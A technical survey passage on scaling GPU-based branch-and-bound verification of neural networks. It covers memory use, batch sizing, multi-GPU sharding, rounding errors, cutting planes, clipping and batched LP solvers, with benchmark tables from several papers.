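Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, measured how much memory all this takes. They ran exactly ten rounds of β-CROWN on a small, fully connected MNIST network whose weights occupy about 1.5 megabytes. The peak was 212 megabytes with a batch size of 512 and 1,537 megabytes with 4,096. Two measurements are enough to fit a line:

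$$\frac{1537.3 - 211.7}{4096 - 512} \approx 0.37 \text{ MB per unit of batch size},$$

plus a fixed 22 megabytes. At the larger batch size, the weights were less than 0.1% of the peak.

The network's name, 256x6, suggests six layers of 256 neurons. If so, 0.37 megabytes holds about 60 numbers per neuron. A single slope for each neuron would take 6 kilobytes, so nearly all the memory must go to the extra sets of slopes for different layers and outputs, the optimiser's copies and the stored coefficients. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute almost all of the peak memory to the slopes, but they did not measure the other parts separately.

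For networks that sort CIFAR-100 images into 100 classes, they used a batch size of only 64. Memory use peaked at 960 megabytes for a medium-sized ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcuts between layers. If little of that memory was fixed regardless of batch size, each unit of batch size took about 15 megabytes, or 40 times the MNIST figure. At these rates, one of their 48-gigabyte GPUs could hold a batch of about 130,000 for the MNIST network and 3,200 for the ResNet.

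A larger ResNet with 95 megabytes of weights needed 4.6 gigabytes of memory before any branching, including more than 4 gigabytes for slopes. To prove that a CIFAR-100 image keeps its label, a verifier must compare that label with 99 others, and each comparison has its own best slopes. MathWorks's default is to bound at most 32 labels at a time before branching, so 99 comparisons take four passes.

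Weight size is a poor guide to memory use. A small vision transformer with 0.3 megabytes of weights peaked at 1,020 megabytes of memory, although its search covered only 78 subproblems. It also failed at first because the software had recorded array shapes at a batch size of 1, and those shapes no longer fit when branch and bound increased the batch. Vorobyov and Ilyushin had to correct three operations before it would run.

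### Making room for larger batches

Sharing slopes within a layer, as Wang and colleagues did, saves the most memory. On the base network, each subproblem would otherwise have 4.8 million separate slope variables. Their values alone would take 19 megabytes per subproblem, or 39 gigabytes for a batch of 2,048 child subproblems. With about 10,000 shared variables per subproblem, the batch needs 82 megabytes. Sharing is off by default in auto_LiRPA, whose documentation recommends it for very large models but warns that it loosens the bounds slightly.

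Storing slopes only for unstable neurons (sparse slopes) doesn't loosen the bounds, because the other neurons have no slope to choose. On the base network, typically about 1,300 of the 3,172 neurons are unstable, so this cuts slope storage by more than half. MathWorks lists sparse slopes as on by default.

The list of open subproblems also takes up memory, which is why Xu and colleagues limited theirs to 12,000. α,β-CROWN keeps the list in the computer's main memory and copies one batch at a time to the GPU. For the base network with shared slopes, a subproblem's bounds and slopes take about 65 kilobytes, so a million subproblems fit in about 65 gigabytes of main memory. Copying 1,024 parents to the GPU and 2,048 children back moves 200 megabytes, which takes 20 milliseconds at 10 gigabytes per second. The round itself takes more than a second at the rate β-CROWN reached on this network.

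Copying can become a bottleneck when rounds are short or the data is large. *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models* (2026) therefore transfers only the bounds, plus the values of the decision variables when a child starts from its parent's solution. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) similarly divides the work on sparse regression problems. The GPU does the numerical work on whole batches, and the CPU keeps the records that prove the final answer.

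### Setting the batch size

Published batch sizes vary with the network, from 8 to 4,096 parent subproblems in the β-CROWN experiments alone. MathWorks gives 64 as the default. Vorobyov and Ilyushin say auto_LiRPA can handle up to hundreds of thousands of subproblems in one pass, and their MNIST measurements make this plausible for small networks.

A fixed batch size is wasteful if it is too small and crashes the run if it is too large. The `auto_enlarge_batch_size` option in α,β-CROWN raises the batch size during the search when there is memory to spare. Among other branch-and-bound solvers, GEAR starts with two boxes and doubles the batch as long as the last one was full and less than 45% of the memory is reserved. If it runs out of memory, it puts the boxes back on the list and halves the batch size permanently. *B$^3$-PWL* (2026), which solves optimisation problems with piecewise-linear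 functions, measures memory use after each round and adjusts the batch size to bring that use towards 85% of the total, at most doubling the batch each time.

The idea predates neural network verification on GPUs. *An Adaptative Multi-GPU based Branch-and-Bound. A Case Study* (2012) used it for scheduling jobs on a sequence of machines. Earlier experiments had shown that bounding on a GPU was efficient only with pools of thousands of subproblems, so the program repeatedly doubled the pool size and measured the efficiency.

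### Where a batch loses time

Batches are nearly empty in the early rounds of a search, which matters little in a tree with a million nodes but more in a small one. If $a = 7b$, a tree with 31 parents processed over five rounds takes $5a + 31b = 66b$, while processing all 31 in a single round would take $a + 31b = 38b$.

α,β-CROWN can fill the early rounds by splitting several levels at once. *B$^3$-PWL* borrowed this mechanism, and uses it when its list contains fewer than 90% of the subproblems needed for a full batch. From 16 open subproblems, splitting six neurons in each gives 1,024 pieces. The verifier has to choose all six without seeing the bounds in between, so some choices will be poor and some pieces unnecessary. They take up slots that would otherwise have been empty, though they can still leave more open subproblems for later rounds.

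In the MNIST runs, Vorobyov and Ilyushin's verifier appears to have used more than single splits. Its run with a batch size of 4,096 covered 49,888 subproblems, while ten rounds of single splits can produce at most 2,046 children from one root, or 20,460 from ten roots, one per digit.

Picking many subproblems at once also changes the order of the search. A verifier that handles one at a time can always take the one with the lowest bound, while a batch also includes many with higher bounds. If the property holds, this does almost no harm. A subproblem is finished when its lower bound reaches 0, and that threshold never changes, so the verifier has to bound every open subproblem eventually. Li and colleagues give a version of the loop that takes each batch from the top of a stack, without ranking the subproblems. Working on the newest subproblems keeps the list short. Taking the lowest bounds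 first raises the overall bound fastest, which helps if the search has to stop early.

When the property is false, the order in which subproblems are bounded matters, because a search that goes straight to the counterexample never needs most of the other bounds. Order matters even more in general optimisation, where the threshold is the best solution found so far, because finding a better solution earlier might have made some bounds unnecessary. *PaNGEA* (2026) therefore uses half of each batch to look for good solutions and divides the other half equally between the search-tree nodes with the lowest bounds and those with the highest.

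Running every subproblem in a batch for the same number of iterations causes the third kind of waste. In the two-neuron example, the bound on the branch $x \ge 0$ became positive after 12 of 20 iterations, so the remaining eight were unnecessary. The hard subproblems tend to determine how many iterations the whole batch runs. According to *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, BaDNB uses the recent progress of the subproblem with the lowest bound to decide whether to switch the whole batch to a setting with more iterations.

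Pruning within an iteration, another option in α,β-CROWN, removes subproblems from the batch once their bounds are good enough. If half of 2,048 child subproblems are finished after five of 20 iterations, removing them cuts the work on rows of coefficients by 37.5%. Pruning does not reduce the number of GPU kernel launches, so it helps little when the batch is small. GenBaB's power-grid settings turn it off.

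A program can also avoid the shared schedule by giving each LP its own portion of the GPU, so the others continue when one finishes. Alston, Gottlieb and Stuber (2026) present an iterative LP solver that does this in *Deterministic Global Optimization Using GPUs for the Lower-Bounding Problem*. They tested it on 10,000 LPs from each of 124 optimisation problems, and it was faster than all its competitors on 65% of the problems. Each problem had fewer than 100 variables and fewer than 1,000 constraints. The base network's LP has about 9,400 variables, so it is far from clear that the method would work as well there.

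### Dividing the work among several GPUs

A second GPU can hold part of the network, part of the batch or both. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two ways of dividing the network that are used in training large models.

In tensor parallelism, each GPU stores part of a weight matrix and does that part of the multiplication. The GPUs then add up their partial results. For a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, the weights alone take about 4 gigabytes. CROWN with a batch size of 2,048 needed 26.8 gigabytes on one GPU, or 13.5 gigabytes on each of two.

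Tensor parallelism made the bounds much looser on deeper networks. Exact intermediate bounds would have required communication at every step of extra backward passes, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval arithmetic for neurons in the part of the network split across GPUs. They illustrate the loss with $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$, where both inputs lie in $[-1,1]$. The sum $y_1 + y_2$ equals $2x_1$, which lies in $[-2,2]$, but interval arithmetic treats $y_1$ and $y_2$ as independent and gives $[-4,4]$. This error grows with depth. On MNIST networks, the lower bound changed by 5.6 with four layers and by 792 with six, which made the six-layer bound useless.

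Their other method, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the storage. Each GPU keeps half of every weight matrix. Just before a layer's calculation, the GPUs exchange their halves so that each has the full matrix, and afterwards they delete what they received. The arithmetic is unchanged, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. The table gives the peak memory in megabytes:

| Calculation | One GPU | Each of two GPUs |
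|---|---|---|
| CROWN, 4 layers of 4,096 neurons | 3,800 | 2,527 |
| CROWN, 4 layers of 8,192 neurons | 14,759 | 9,782 |
| CROWN, 8 layers of 4,096 neurons | 16,726 | 10,232 |
| Branch and bound, MNIST, batch size 512 | 211.7 | 215.7 |
| Branch and bound, MNIST, batch size 4,096 | 1,537.3 | 1,541.4 |
| Branch and bound, medium ResNet, batch size 64 | 960 | 930 |

Dividing the weights between GPUs cut memory use by 34–39% when a single CROWN calculation on a wide network filled the GPU's memory, but it saved almost nothing in branch and bound. Dividing the MNIST network's weights in half would free only 0.75 megabytes per GPU, enough to raise the batch size by two, while the exchange between GPUs needed about 4 megabytes.

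An early version of the experiment showed a 27-fold advantage for the two-GPU method. The single-GPU runs had used automatic batch enlargement and pruning within iterations, while the two-GPU runs had both turned off to keep the GPUs synchronized, so the two versions were working on different numbers of subproblems. Vorobyov and Ilyushin added a setting that fixes the batch size and disables these options for both, and the advantage disappeared. The same mistake could affect any comparison of verifiers that adjust their batches during a run, unless the comparison also reports how many subproblems each verifier bounded.

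Dividing the batch looks more promising for branch and bound, since most of the memory grows with the batch. If two GPUs each held the whole MNIST network and bounded half of a batch of 4,096, each would need about 780 megabytes, instead of 1,541 for the whole batch on one GPU, according to the fitted line. The GPUs would need to communicate only to share out the open subproblems. Throughput could nearly double as long as both had enough work, though doubling it would add only one level to a full binary tree in the same time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin leave both this and dividing the slopes to future work.

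### Double precision and rounding

The guarantees of bound propagation hold for exact arithmetic, but a GPU rounds after every operation. Single precision keeps about 7 significant digits and double precision about 16. α,β-CROWN uses single precision by default.

Rounding can turn a negative bound into a false proof. Suppose the last step of a bound calculation adds $-16{,}777{,}216$, $-1$ and $16{,}777{,}216$. The exact sum is $-1$. In single precision, the first two numbers add up to $-16{,}777{,}217$, which the format cannot represent, so the GPU rounds it to $-16{,}777{,}216$. Adding the third number then gives 0, so the verifier discards a subproblem that may contain a counterexample.

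Adding the two large numbers first would have given the correct answer. The order in which a GPU adds numbers often depends on the batch size or the type of hardware, so the same bound can differ slightly between runs. Dividing the calculation between two GPUs changed Vorobyov and Ilyushin's bounds by about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, even on a network where the method is exact in theory. MathWorks lists an option for deterministic algorithms, which are slower but more reproducible, though they can still repeat the same wrong answer.

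Errors of this size matter only when a bound is very close to 0, but a branch-and-bound proof may depend on hundreds of thousands of bounds, and the verifier stops work on each one soon after it becomes positive. A safe verifier can subtract the largest possible rounding error from each bound. For a sum of $n$ products, this is roughly

$$n\,u \sum_j |a_j x_j|,$$

where $u$ is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ in single precision and $10^{-16}$ in double. With 3,072 inputs and absolute values that add up to 10, the margin is about 0.002 in single precision, and errors from earlier layers add to it. That could keep some subproblems open that would otherwise be finished. In double precision the margin is about $3 \times 10^{-12}$, too small to affect the search.

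Double precision takes twice the memory of single precision, so the largest possible batch is half the size. How much it slows arithmetic depends on the GPU. On an RTX 3090 or an A40, the cards used in the β-CROWN and Vorobyov experiments, peak arithmetic speed in double precision is 1/64 of that in single precision. On an A100, which NVIDIA built for data centres and scientific computing, it is half. A verifier may not slow down by the full factor. If arithmetic takes only about one of the 570 microseconds β-CROWN spends per branch, then even 64 times as much would add little, and moving twice as many bytes would matter more. Large networks with dense layers would slow down by closer to the full factor.

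Most of the work can stay in single precision. Any slopes between 0 and 1 and any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, so rounding errors in the gradient steps can loosen the bound but not invalidate it. Only the final bound and the intermediate bounds it relies on need to be calculated in a way that accounts for rounding errors. GEAR, for example, solves LPs in ordinary floating-point arithmetic on the CPU. It then ignores the solver's own bound, sets any negative multipliers to 0, and puts the multipliers into a rigorous bound formula on the GPU. A neural network verifier could likewise recompute the bound rigorously for each subproblem it is about to discard, which would add one pass to the 40 or so that β-CROWN already makes.

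## 2022–2026: tighter bounds return as batched GPU operations

A GPU verifier can use tighter bounds without becoming too slow if it computes them for a whole batch of subproblems at once, and from 2022 on researchers looked for methods that worked this way. To save time overall, each method still had to reduce the number of subproblems by a larger factor than it increased the time spent on each one.

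### Constraints on several neurons

The triangle relaxation treats each ReLU separately, so it allows combinations of outputs that no input can produce. Take two ReLUs with inputs $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$, where both $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie in $[-1,1]$, and let

$$f = x_1 - g_1 - g_2 + 1.5.$$

Each ReLU's input ranges from $-2$ to 2. The upper sides of the triangles are $(h_1+2)/2$ and $(h_2+2)/2$, which add up to $x_1 + 2$, so the LP bound on $f$ is $-0.5$. In the real network the two outputs satisfy a stricter joint condition,

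$$g_1 + g_2 \le \frac{h_1 + h_2}{2} + 1,$$

whose right-hand side is only $x_1 + 1$. With this constraint the bound rises to 0.5, the true minimum. Without it, splitting either neuron leaves two children whose LP bounds are still $-0.5$, so the search has to split both neurons and needs seven bounds instead of one.

*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) introduced MN-BaB, a GPU verifier built around such constraints. MN-BaB takes the constraints from PRIMA, an incomplete verifier from the same group at ETH Zurich, and enforces them the way β-CROWN enforces splits. Each constraint gets a multiplier $\gamma \ge 0$. The backward pass subtracts the constraint's right-hand side from its left-hand side, multiplies the difference by $\gamma$, and adds the result. In the example, $\gamma = 1$ cancels everything except the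 constant 0.5. The GPU improves these multipliers, the slopes and the split multipliers together by gradient steps.

Ferrari and colleagues do not report the time per subproblem. The nearest figure is the time for a single bound without branching, which they measured on two residual networks with the same architecture. They had regularised ResNet6-B more heavily in training, which makes it easier to verify. The table gives the share of 100 images verified and the mean time:

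| Version | ResNet6-A | ResNet6-B |
|---|---|---|
| One bound, single-neuron relaxation | 30%, 0.4 s | 58%, 0.7 s |
| One bound, multi-neuron constraints | 39%, 13.2 s | 61%, 4.1 s |
| Full search, single-neuron relaxation | 42%, 247 s | 61%, 78 s |
| Full search, multi-neuron constraints | 47%, 213 s | 63%, 66 s |
| Same, with new splitting rules | 55%, 171 s | 67%, 38 s |

With the constraints, the single bound took 33 times as long to compute on the first network and 6 times as long on the second. The constraints also reduced the number of subproblems needed to reach a given bound by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Even if every subproblem took 33 times as long, a hundredfold reduction would cut the total time to a third. The mean times fell by only about 15%, because runs that timed out dominate both means. On individual hard properties, the version with single-neuron relaxations and BaBSR's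 splits took up to 33 times as long as the complete method.

Some of that gain came from better splits. A positive $\gamma$ means that the constraint is tightening the bound, so Ferrari and colleagues score each neuron by how strongly the active constraints depend on it. This takes no extra backward pass, and on most properties it shrank the tree by another one to two orders of magnitude. They also divide each score by the number of arithmetic operations the split will require. MN-BaB recomputes the intermediate bounds of the layers after the split neuron, so a split near the output requires far fewer operations than one near the input. This adjustment made the search about 50% faster on average.

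On the same two networks, β-CROWN verified 52% and 67% of the images, in 263 and 106 seconds. MN-BaB's advantage disappeared on the smallest networks, where ERAN, using PRIMA's constraints and a partial mixed-integer encoding, did better than all the branch-and-bound verifiers. On one MNIST network, ERAN verified 73.2% of the images, the same share that attacks had failed to break.

### Cutting planes

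A cutting plane is a linear inequality that holds for every real run of the network but excludes part of the relaxation. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* introduced GCP-CROWN, a verifier that takes cuts generated on the CPU by CPLEX, a commercial integer-programming solver, and enforces them on the GPU with one multiplier per cut. A cut generated once can then tighten the bounds on thousands of subproblems.

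BICCOS, which Duo Zhou and others introduced in 2024, gets its cuts from the search itself. Let $a_j$ be 1 if neuron $j$ is on and 0 if it is off. Suppose the verifier has closed a subproblem in which neurons 1 and 3 are on and neuron 2 is off. No counterexample can have this pattern, so

$$a_1 + (1 - a_2) + a_3 \le 2.$$

This cut is useless elsewhere in the same tree because every other subproblem already differs from the closed one in at least one split. BICCOS therefore looks for splits that were unnecessary for the proof. If the proof still works without the split on neuron 1, the shorter cut $(1-a_2) + a_3 \le 1$ also applies where neuron 1 is off. Planet's learned clauses had the same purpose, but Planet solved a series of LPs to find each one.

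Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, compared both methods with β-CROWN on several CIFAR-10 networks. These are the averages for two of them, with the time per subproblem worked out from the other columns:

| Network | Method | Verified | Subproblems | Time | Time per subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | β-CROWN | 45.5% | 12,621 | 5.3 s | 0.42 ms |
| CNN-A-Adv | GCP-CROWN | 48.5% | 8,186 | 4.8 s | 0.59 ms |
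| CNN-A-Adv | BICCOS | 48.5% | 3,623 | 3.9 s | 1.08 ms |
| CNN-B-Adv | β-CROWN | 47.0% | 7,256 | 8.3 s | 1.14 ms |
| CNN-B-Adv | GCP-CROWN | 49.5% | 9,846 | 12.2 s | 1.24 ms |
| CNN-B-Adv | BICCOS | 51.0% | 5,758 | 10.8 s | 1.87 ms |

Each average covers only the images that the method verified, so a method that also solves harder images can appear slower. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS verified the same share of images on CNN-A-Adv, so comparing their averages there is fairer. BICCOS needed 2.3 times fewer subproblems than GCP-CROWN but took 1.8 times as long on each.

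Cuts benefit less from batching when a network has many classes. Each CIFAR-100 image needs 99 comparisons, and each TinyImageNet image needs 199. The basic verifier bounds all of an image's comparisons together, but the cutting-plane code handles them one at a time.

### The constraint that is already there

β-CROWN keeps the intermediate bounds from the root because recomputing them in every subproblem would take too long. Zhou and colleagues found a faster way to tighten them. They reuse the linear bounds that earlier passes have already computed for the neurons, and add the constraints that the search has accumulated.

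Here is a case from their appendix. A network has two inputs, $x_1 \in [-1,2]$ and $x_2 \in [-2,1]$, and

$$h_1 = x_1 - 7x_2 + 6, \qquad h_2 = 5x_1 - x_2 - 7, \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2).$$

At the root, $h_2$ ranges from $-13$ to 5. If the search imposes $h_1 \le 0$, then $f = -\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$. The constraint also implies that $h_2$ is at most $-3$, so the second neuron is always off and $f$ is 0. β-CROWN enforces the constraint but keeps the root's triangle, whose upper side is $\frac{5}{18}(h_2 + 13)$. At $h_2 = -3$ this line allows an output of 2.78, so the best possible bound is $-2.78$ and the verifier has to split again. An exact LP with the same triangle would also return $-2.78$.

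Complete clipping, the tighter of the two methods in *Clip-and-Verify*, finds the missing bound on $h_2$. The general problem is to minimise $a^\top x + c$ over a box with centre $x_0$ and half-widths $\epsilon_j$, subject to one linear constraint $r^\top x + t \le 0$. With a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$ on the constraint, the minimum over the box has the usual closed form:

$$D(\beta) = (a + \beta r)^\top x_0 - \sum_j |a_j + \beta r_j|\,\epsilon_j + c + \beta t.$$

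However many inputs there are, only $\beta$ remains to be chosen. The function $D$ is concave and piecewise linear, so its slope never increases. The slope changes only where a coefficient $a_j + \beta r_j$ crosses zero, at $\beta = -a_j/r_j$, and it drops there by $2|r_j|\epsilon_j$. The algorithm sorts these breakpoints and subtracts the drops one by one from the initial slope until the slope is no longer positive, which gives the exact optimum. Sorting $n$ breakpoints takes time proportional to $n \log n$, and the method needs no step sizes or repeated gradient passes. GPUs have fast batched routines for sorting and running sums, so the method can handle many neurons in many subproblems at once.

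For the upper bound on $h_2$ the signs are reversed, and the algorithm looks for the lowest point of a convex function. The breakpoints are at $\frac17$ and 5:

| Range of $\beta$ | Upper bound on $h_2$ |
|---|---|
| 0 to $\frac17$ | $5 - 22\beta$ |
| $\frac17$ to 5 | $2 - \beta$ |
| above 5 | $-13 + 2\beta$ |

The lowest value is $-3$, at $\beta = 5$, and it closes the subproblem without another split.

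With several constraints, the algorithm optimises each one's multiplier in turn while the others stay fixed. A single pass may miss the optimum, but the bound is still valid. Taking the constraints closest to the centre of the box first improved about 4% of the bounds on one problem, and half of those improvements were below 0.03%.

### Shrinking the box

Relaxed clipping is less precise but much faster. It replaces the part of the box that satisfies the constraint with the smallest box around that part. To find the new limit on one input, it sets every other input to the value that makes the constraint easiest to satisfy. In the example, the constraint is $x_1 - 7x_2 + 6 \le 0$. Setting $x_2 = 1$ gives $x_1 \le 1$, and setting $x_1 = -1$ gives $x_2 \ge \frac57$. Over the smaller box, $h_2$ is at most $-2.71$, which is looser than $-3$ but still proves that the neuron is off.

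The verifier uses the same shrunken box for every neuron in the subproblem. It keeps the linear bounds it computed earlier and only recomputes their minima and maxima over this box. On a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, while a new round of bound propagation could take 10 seconds. If a new lower limit on an input exceeds its upper limit, the subproblem is empty and the verifier discards it without computing a bound.

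The source of the constraints depends on what the search splits. When it splits a neuron, the split itself gives a constraint. If the branch requires $h_j \ge 0$, then the known linear upper bound on $h_j$ must also be at least 0. When the search splits the input box, the constraint comes from the failed proof. Bound propagation has returned $f(x) \ge a^\top x + c$, so the property already holds wherever the right-hand side is at least 0, and only the part of the box with $a^\top x + c \le 0$ needs more work. Earlier verifiers computed the minimum of the right-hand side and then discarded the inequality. Zhou and colleagues split the box first and then clip each child with its parent's inequality, which removes more of the box than clipping before the split.

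### Against an LP solver

A conventional LP solver could compute the same bounds, so Zhou and colleagues ran Gurobi inside their search and compared it with complete clipping on a hard aircraft collision-avoidance problem. They also stopped Gurobi's dual simplex method after a fixed number of iterations, which still gives a valid bound.

| Method | Time per round | Mean error of the bound |
|---|---|---|
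| Gurobi, 1 iteration | 2.08 s | 0.401 |
| Gurobi, 10 iterations | 2.47 s | 0.0007 |
| Gurobi, run to the end | 2.50 s | 0 |
| Complete clipping | 0.0028 s | 0.00085 |

Clipping took 0.0028 seconds and ten simplex iterations took 2.47 seconds, about 880 times as long, with nearly the same error. Each time covers a whole batch of small LPs. The paper's table labels the times "per call" and averages them over 30 million calls, but the label in its text, "per round", must be right. Even at 0.0028 seconds each, 30 million calls would take almost a day, and the verifier finished this problem in about seven seconds.

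Running Gurobi for only one iteration still took 83% of the full solve time, so stopping it early saved little. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the work before the first iteration, when Gurobi simplifies the problem and factorises its first matrix. These networks have only five inputs, so the LPs are tiny and this preparation takes most of the time. On larger LPs, the iterations would take a larger share. The factor of 880 also reflects both a better algorithm for this particular problem and the advantage of a GPU over a CPU.

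They also tried PDLP, Google's first-order LP solver, which is designed for a single very large problem. With a limit of 20 iterations, it took 6.02 seconds and returned no usable answer 38% of the time. This weakness lies more in the software's stopping rules than in the underlying algorithm. The GEAR solver of Zhou and colleagues runs a batched version of the same algorithm on the GPU, but only to suggest multipliers, which it can use even when the algorithm has not converged.

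### Where clipping saves time

Zhou and colleagues tested clipping on three competition benchmarks that α,β-CROWN solves by splitting the input box. The lsnc benchmark covers the stability of neural controllers, acasxu contains the collision-avoidance networks, and nn4sys uses networks from computer systems. The times are totals over all the properties each version verified, so the 115 seconds on lsnc, for example, covers 40 properties. The complete version also shrinks the box.

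| Benchmark | Clipping | Subproblems | Total time | Time per subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | None | 142.3 million | 115 s | 0.81 µs |
| lsnc | Box only | 66.4 million | 98 s | 1.5 µs |
| lsnc | Complete | 5.3 million | 84 s | 16 µs |
| acasxu | None | 7.2 million | 281 s | 39 µs |
| acasxu | Box only | 2.6 million | 150 s | 59 µs |
| acasxu | Complete | 1.5 million | 169 s | 110 µs |
| nn4sys | None | 4.4 million | 1,581 s | 356 µs |
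| nn4sys | Box only | 2.3 million | 1,166 s | 507 µs |
| nn4sys | Complete | 2.1 million | 2,846 s | 1,329 µs |

On lsnc, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by a factor of 27, but each took 19.5 times as long, so the total time fell by only 27%. On nn4sys, it halved the number of subproblems, but each took 3.7 times as long, so the total time rose by 80%. These totals are comparable because all versions verified the same number of properties on each benchmark, 40 on lsnc and 194 on nn4sys.

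Complete clipping increased the time per subproblem by a much smaller factor on nn4sys than on lsnc, but it also removed a much smaller share of the subproblems. On nn4sys, shrinking the box had already removed nearly half of them, and complete clipping removed only 7% of the rest while making each take 2.6 times as long. On lsnc, it removed 92% of the subproblems left after box shrinking.

The paper gives no specific reason for the nn4sys result, but it warns that complete clipping becomes computationally demanding when many subproblems have many unstable neurons and several constraints. The memory needed grows with the product of the batch size, the width of the largest layer and the number of constraints. With 2,048 subproblems, 2,000 neurons and 20 constraints, storing one number for each combination takes about 330 megabytes. A wider network may therefore need a smaller batch, which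 further increases the time per subproblem.

Fixed setup time probably makes the speedup on lsnc look smaller than it is. On the easier acasxu problems, complete clipping cut the average tree from 12,600 subproblems to 6,400, but the time stayed at about 1.0 to 1.1 seconds, so almost all of it must be setup. If each lsnc property also takes a second to set up, the search time fell from 75 to 44 seconds.

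The gains were larger on hard problems. One acasxu property took 5.5 million subproblems and 19.2 seconds without clipping, but 112,000 subproblems and 3.6 seconds with complete clipping. The property from the Gurobi test timed out without clipping. Zhou and colleagues also tried three control problems with a limit of three days. On one, a quadrotor, the version without clipping timed out, while box shrinking finished after 58 hours and 2.6 billion subproblems, and complete clipping after 22 hours and 1.1 billion. Complete clipping also took slightly less time per subproblem than box shrinking, 71 microseconds compared with 80. Only complete clipping solved a larger version of the quadrotor problem, in 29 hours.

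Clipping also sped up verification when the search split neurons. On CNN-A-Adv, β-CROWN verified 45.5% of the images with or without clipping, but clipping shrank the average tree from 12,621 to 1,037 subproblems. Each subproblem took about three times as long, but the time per image still fell from 5.3 to 1.4 seconds.

Image networks have too many neurons to clip them all, so the verifier uses BaBSR's score to choose a few in each layer. This test on another CIFAR-10 network, CNN-A-Mix, varied the number:

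| Neurons clipped per layer | Images verified | Subproblems | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 6,109 | 4.2 s |
| 20 | 86 | 4,462 | 4.2 s |
| 50 | 86 | 4,373 | 4.8 s |
| All | 85 | 1,882 | 8.2 s |

Clipping every neuron shrank the tree to less than a third of its size but made each subproblem take more than six times as long. On lsnc, by contrast, the total time fell each time Zhou and colleagues clipped a larger share of neurons.

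### Two answers to exponential growth

Guan, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *B³-PWL* that a verifier needs only the sign of the minimum, so a loose bound is often enough. In GEAR, Zhou and colleagues accept a looser bound for each box than an LP would give because the GPU bounds so many boxes in each step. They make this argument only for highly nonlinear problems with a small or moderate number of variables.

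Tighter bounds are needed because the tree of subproblems can double at every level, and no hardware can keep up with that. In the slides for *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues call this growth the bottleneck and say that subproblems "must be pruned early and often". Ferrari and colleagues add that splitting a single neuron changes little in large networks with many unstable neurons. A tighter intermediate bound that makes one unstable neuron stable halves the tree's worst-case size.

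How much tighter bounds shrink the search tree depends on how they affect the splits. Raising every bound by the same amount removes a fixed number of levels from the tree, just as a faster GPU lets the verifier search a fixed number of extra levels. But if tighter intermediate bounds make every split 25% more effective, a tree of 20 levels shrinks to 16 levels and becomes 16 times smaller, while a tree of 40 levels shrinks to 32 and becomes 256 times smaller. A GPU that is 16 times as fast gains four levels in both cases. This calculation is idealised because real trees are not full, but it fits the acasxu results, where clipping saved no time on easy problems and a great deal on hard ones.

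Duo Zhou and Huan Zhang worked on both *Clip-and-Verify* and GEAR, which also clips its boxes. Their work differs from the LP verifiers in how it computes a tight bound, since even complete clipping depends on a GPU doing millions of small optimisations together.

### Better splits and partial relaxations

A verifier can also spend more time choosing its splits. Filtered smart branching bounds the two children of each candidate neuron before it decides. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) goes one level further and bounds the grandchildren too. This takes 60 bounds per decision for ten candidates, so the method does it only near the top of the tree. Covering the first five levels takes 31 decisions and 1,860 bounds, or about 0.2% of a million-node search. A bad split at the top also makes the verifier repeat the same work in every branch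 below it.

The scoring rule favours balanced splits. If a split settles $p$ neurons in one child and $q$ in the other, one version of the score is $pq/(p+q+1)$. A split that settles five neurons in each child scores 2.3, while one that settles nine in one child and one in the other scores 0.8. Davis and colleagues added lookahead to α,β-CROWN and to Marabou, a CPU verifier descended from Reluplex, and report solving up to 57% more problems.

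Lookahead can also prove facts that hold in the whole subproblem. If a neuron is on in both children of a simulated split, it must be on in the parent. Marabou keeps these results, but the α,β-CROWN version does not, because CROWN chooses its slopes from the intermediate bounds, so a tighter interval can make the next bound looser. This happened in the two-neuron network when its box shrank from $[-1,1]$ to $[-1,0.9]$.

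*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) uses splitting scores to choose which neurons should get joint constraints. A high score identifies a neuron whose single-neuron relaxation is loose. The method generates joint constraints for a small group of these neurons before splitting them and keeps ordinary relaxations for the rest, so it doesn't have to find joint constraints for the whole network. In Marabou, on fully connected MNIST networks, it solved 49% more problems and reduced the running time by 17%. These are CPU results on small networks, so they don't show whether the constraints would save more time than they take to generate on a GPU.

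### LP solvers on GPUs

None of this work has returned GPU verification to solving an LP at every node, though LP solvers outside verification have changed enough to make that possible. First-order methods such as PDHG, the algorithm behind PDLP, avoid the matrix factorisations that the simplex method needs. Each iteration multiplies the current solution by the constraint matrix and the current multipliers by its transpose, then moves both a short step and clips them to their allowed ranges.

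*Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP* (2026) describes a first-order method that solves a batch of LPs together. NVIDIA's optimiser cuOpt uses such batches to compare possible splits and tighten variable ranges. These LPs can share one constraint matrix, which makes them easy to batch. According to Guan and colleagues, cuOpt still uses a simplex method on the CPU to solve the LP at each node of the main search.

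Guan and colleagues moved the node LPs to the GPU for optimisation problems with piecewise-linear objectives. Their solver first simplifies each LP separately, so the matrices in a batch differ in size and pattern of zeros. It then cuts every matrix into small tiles, drops the all-zero tiles, and packs the rest into one array for the GPU. Each LP has its own step sizes and stops when it converges. On 43 problems, the solver was 9.25 times as fast as cuOpt on average.

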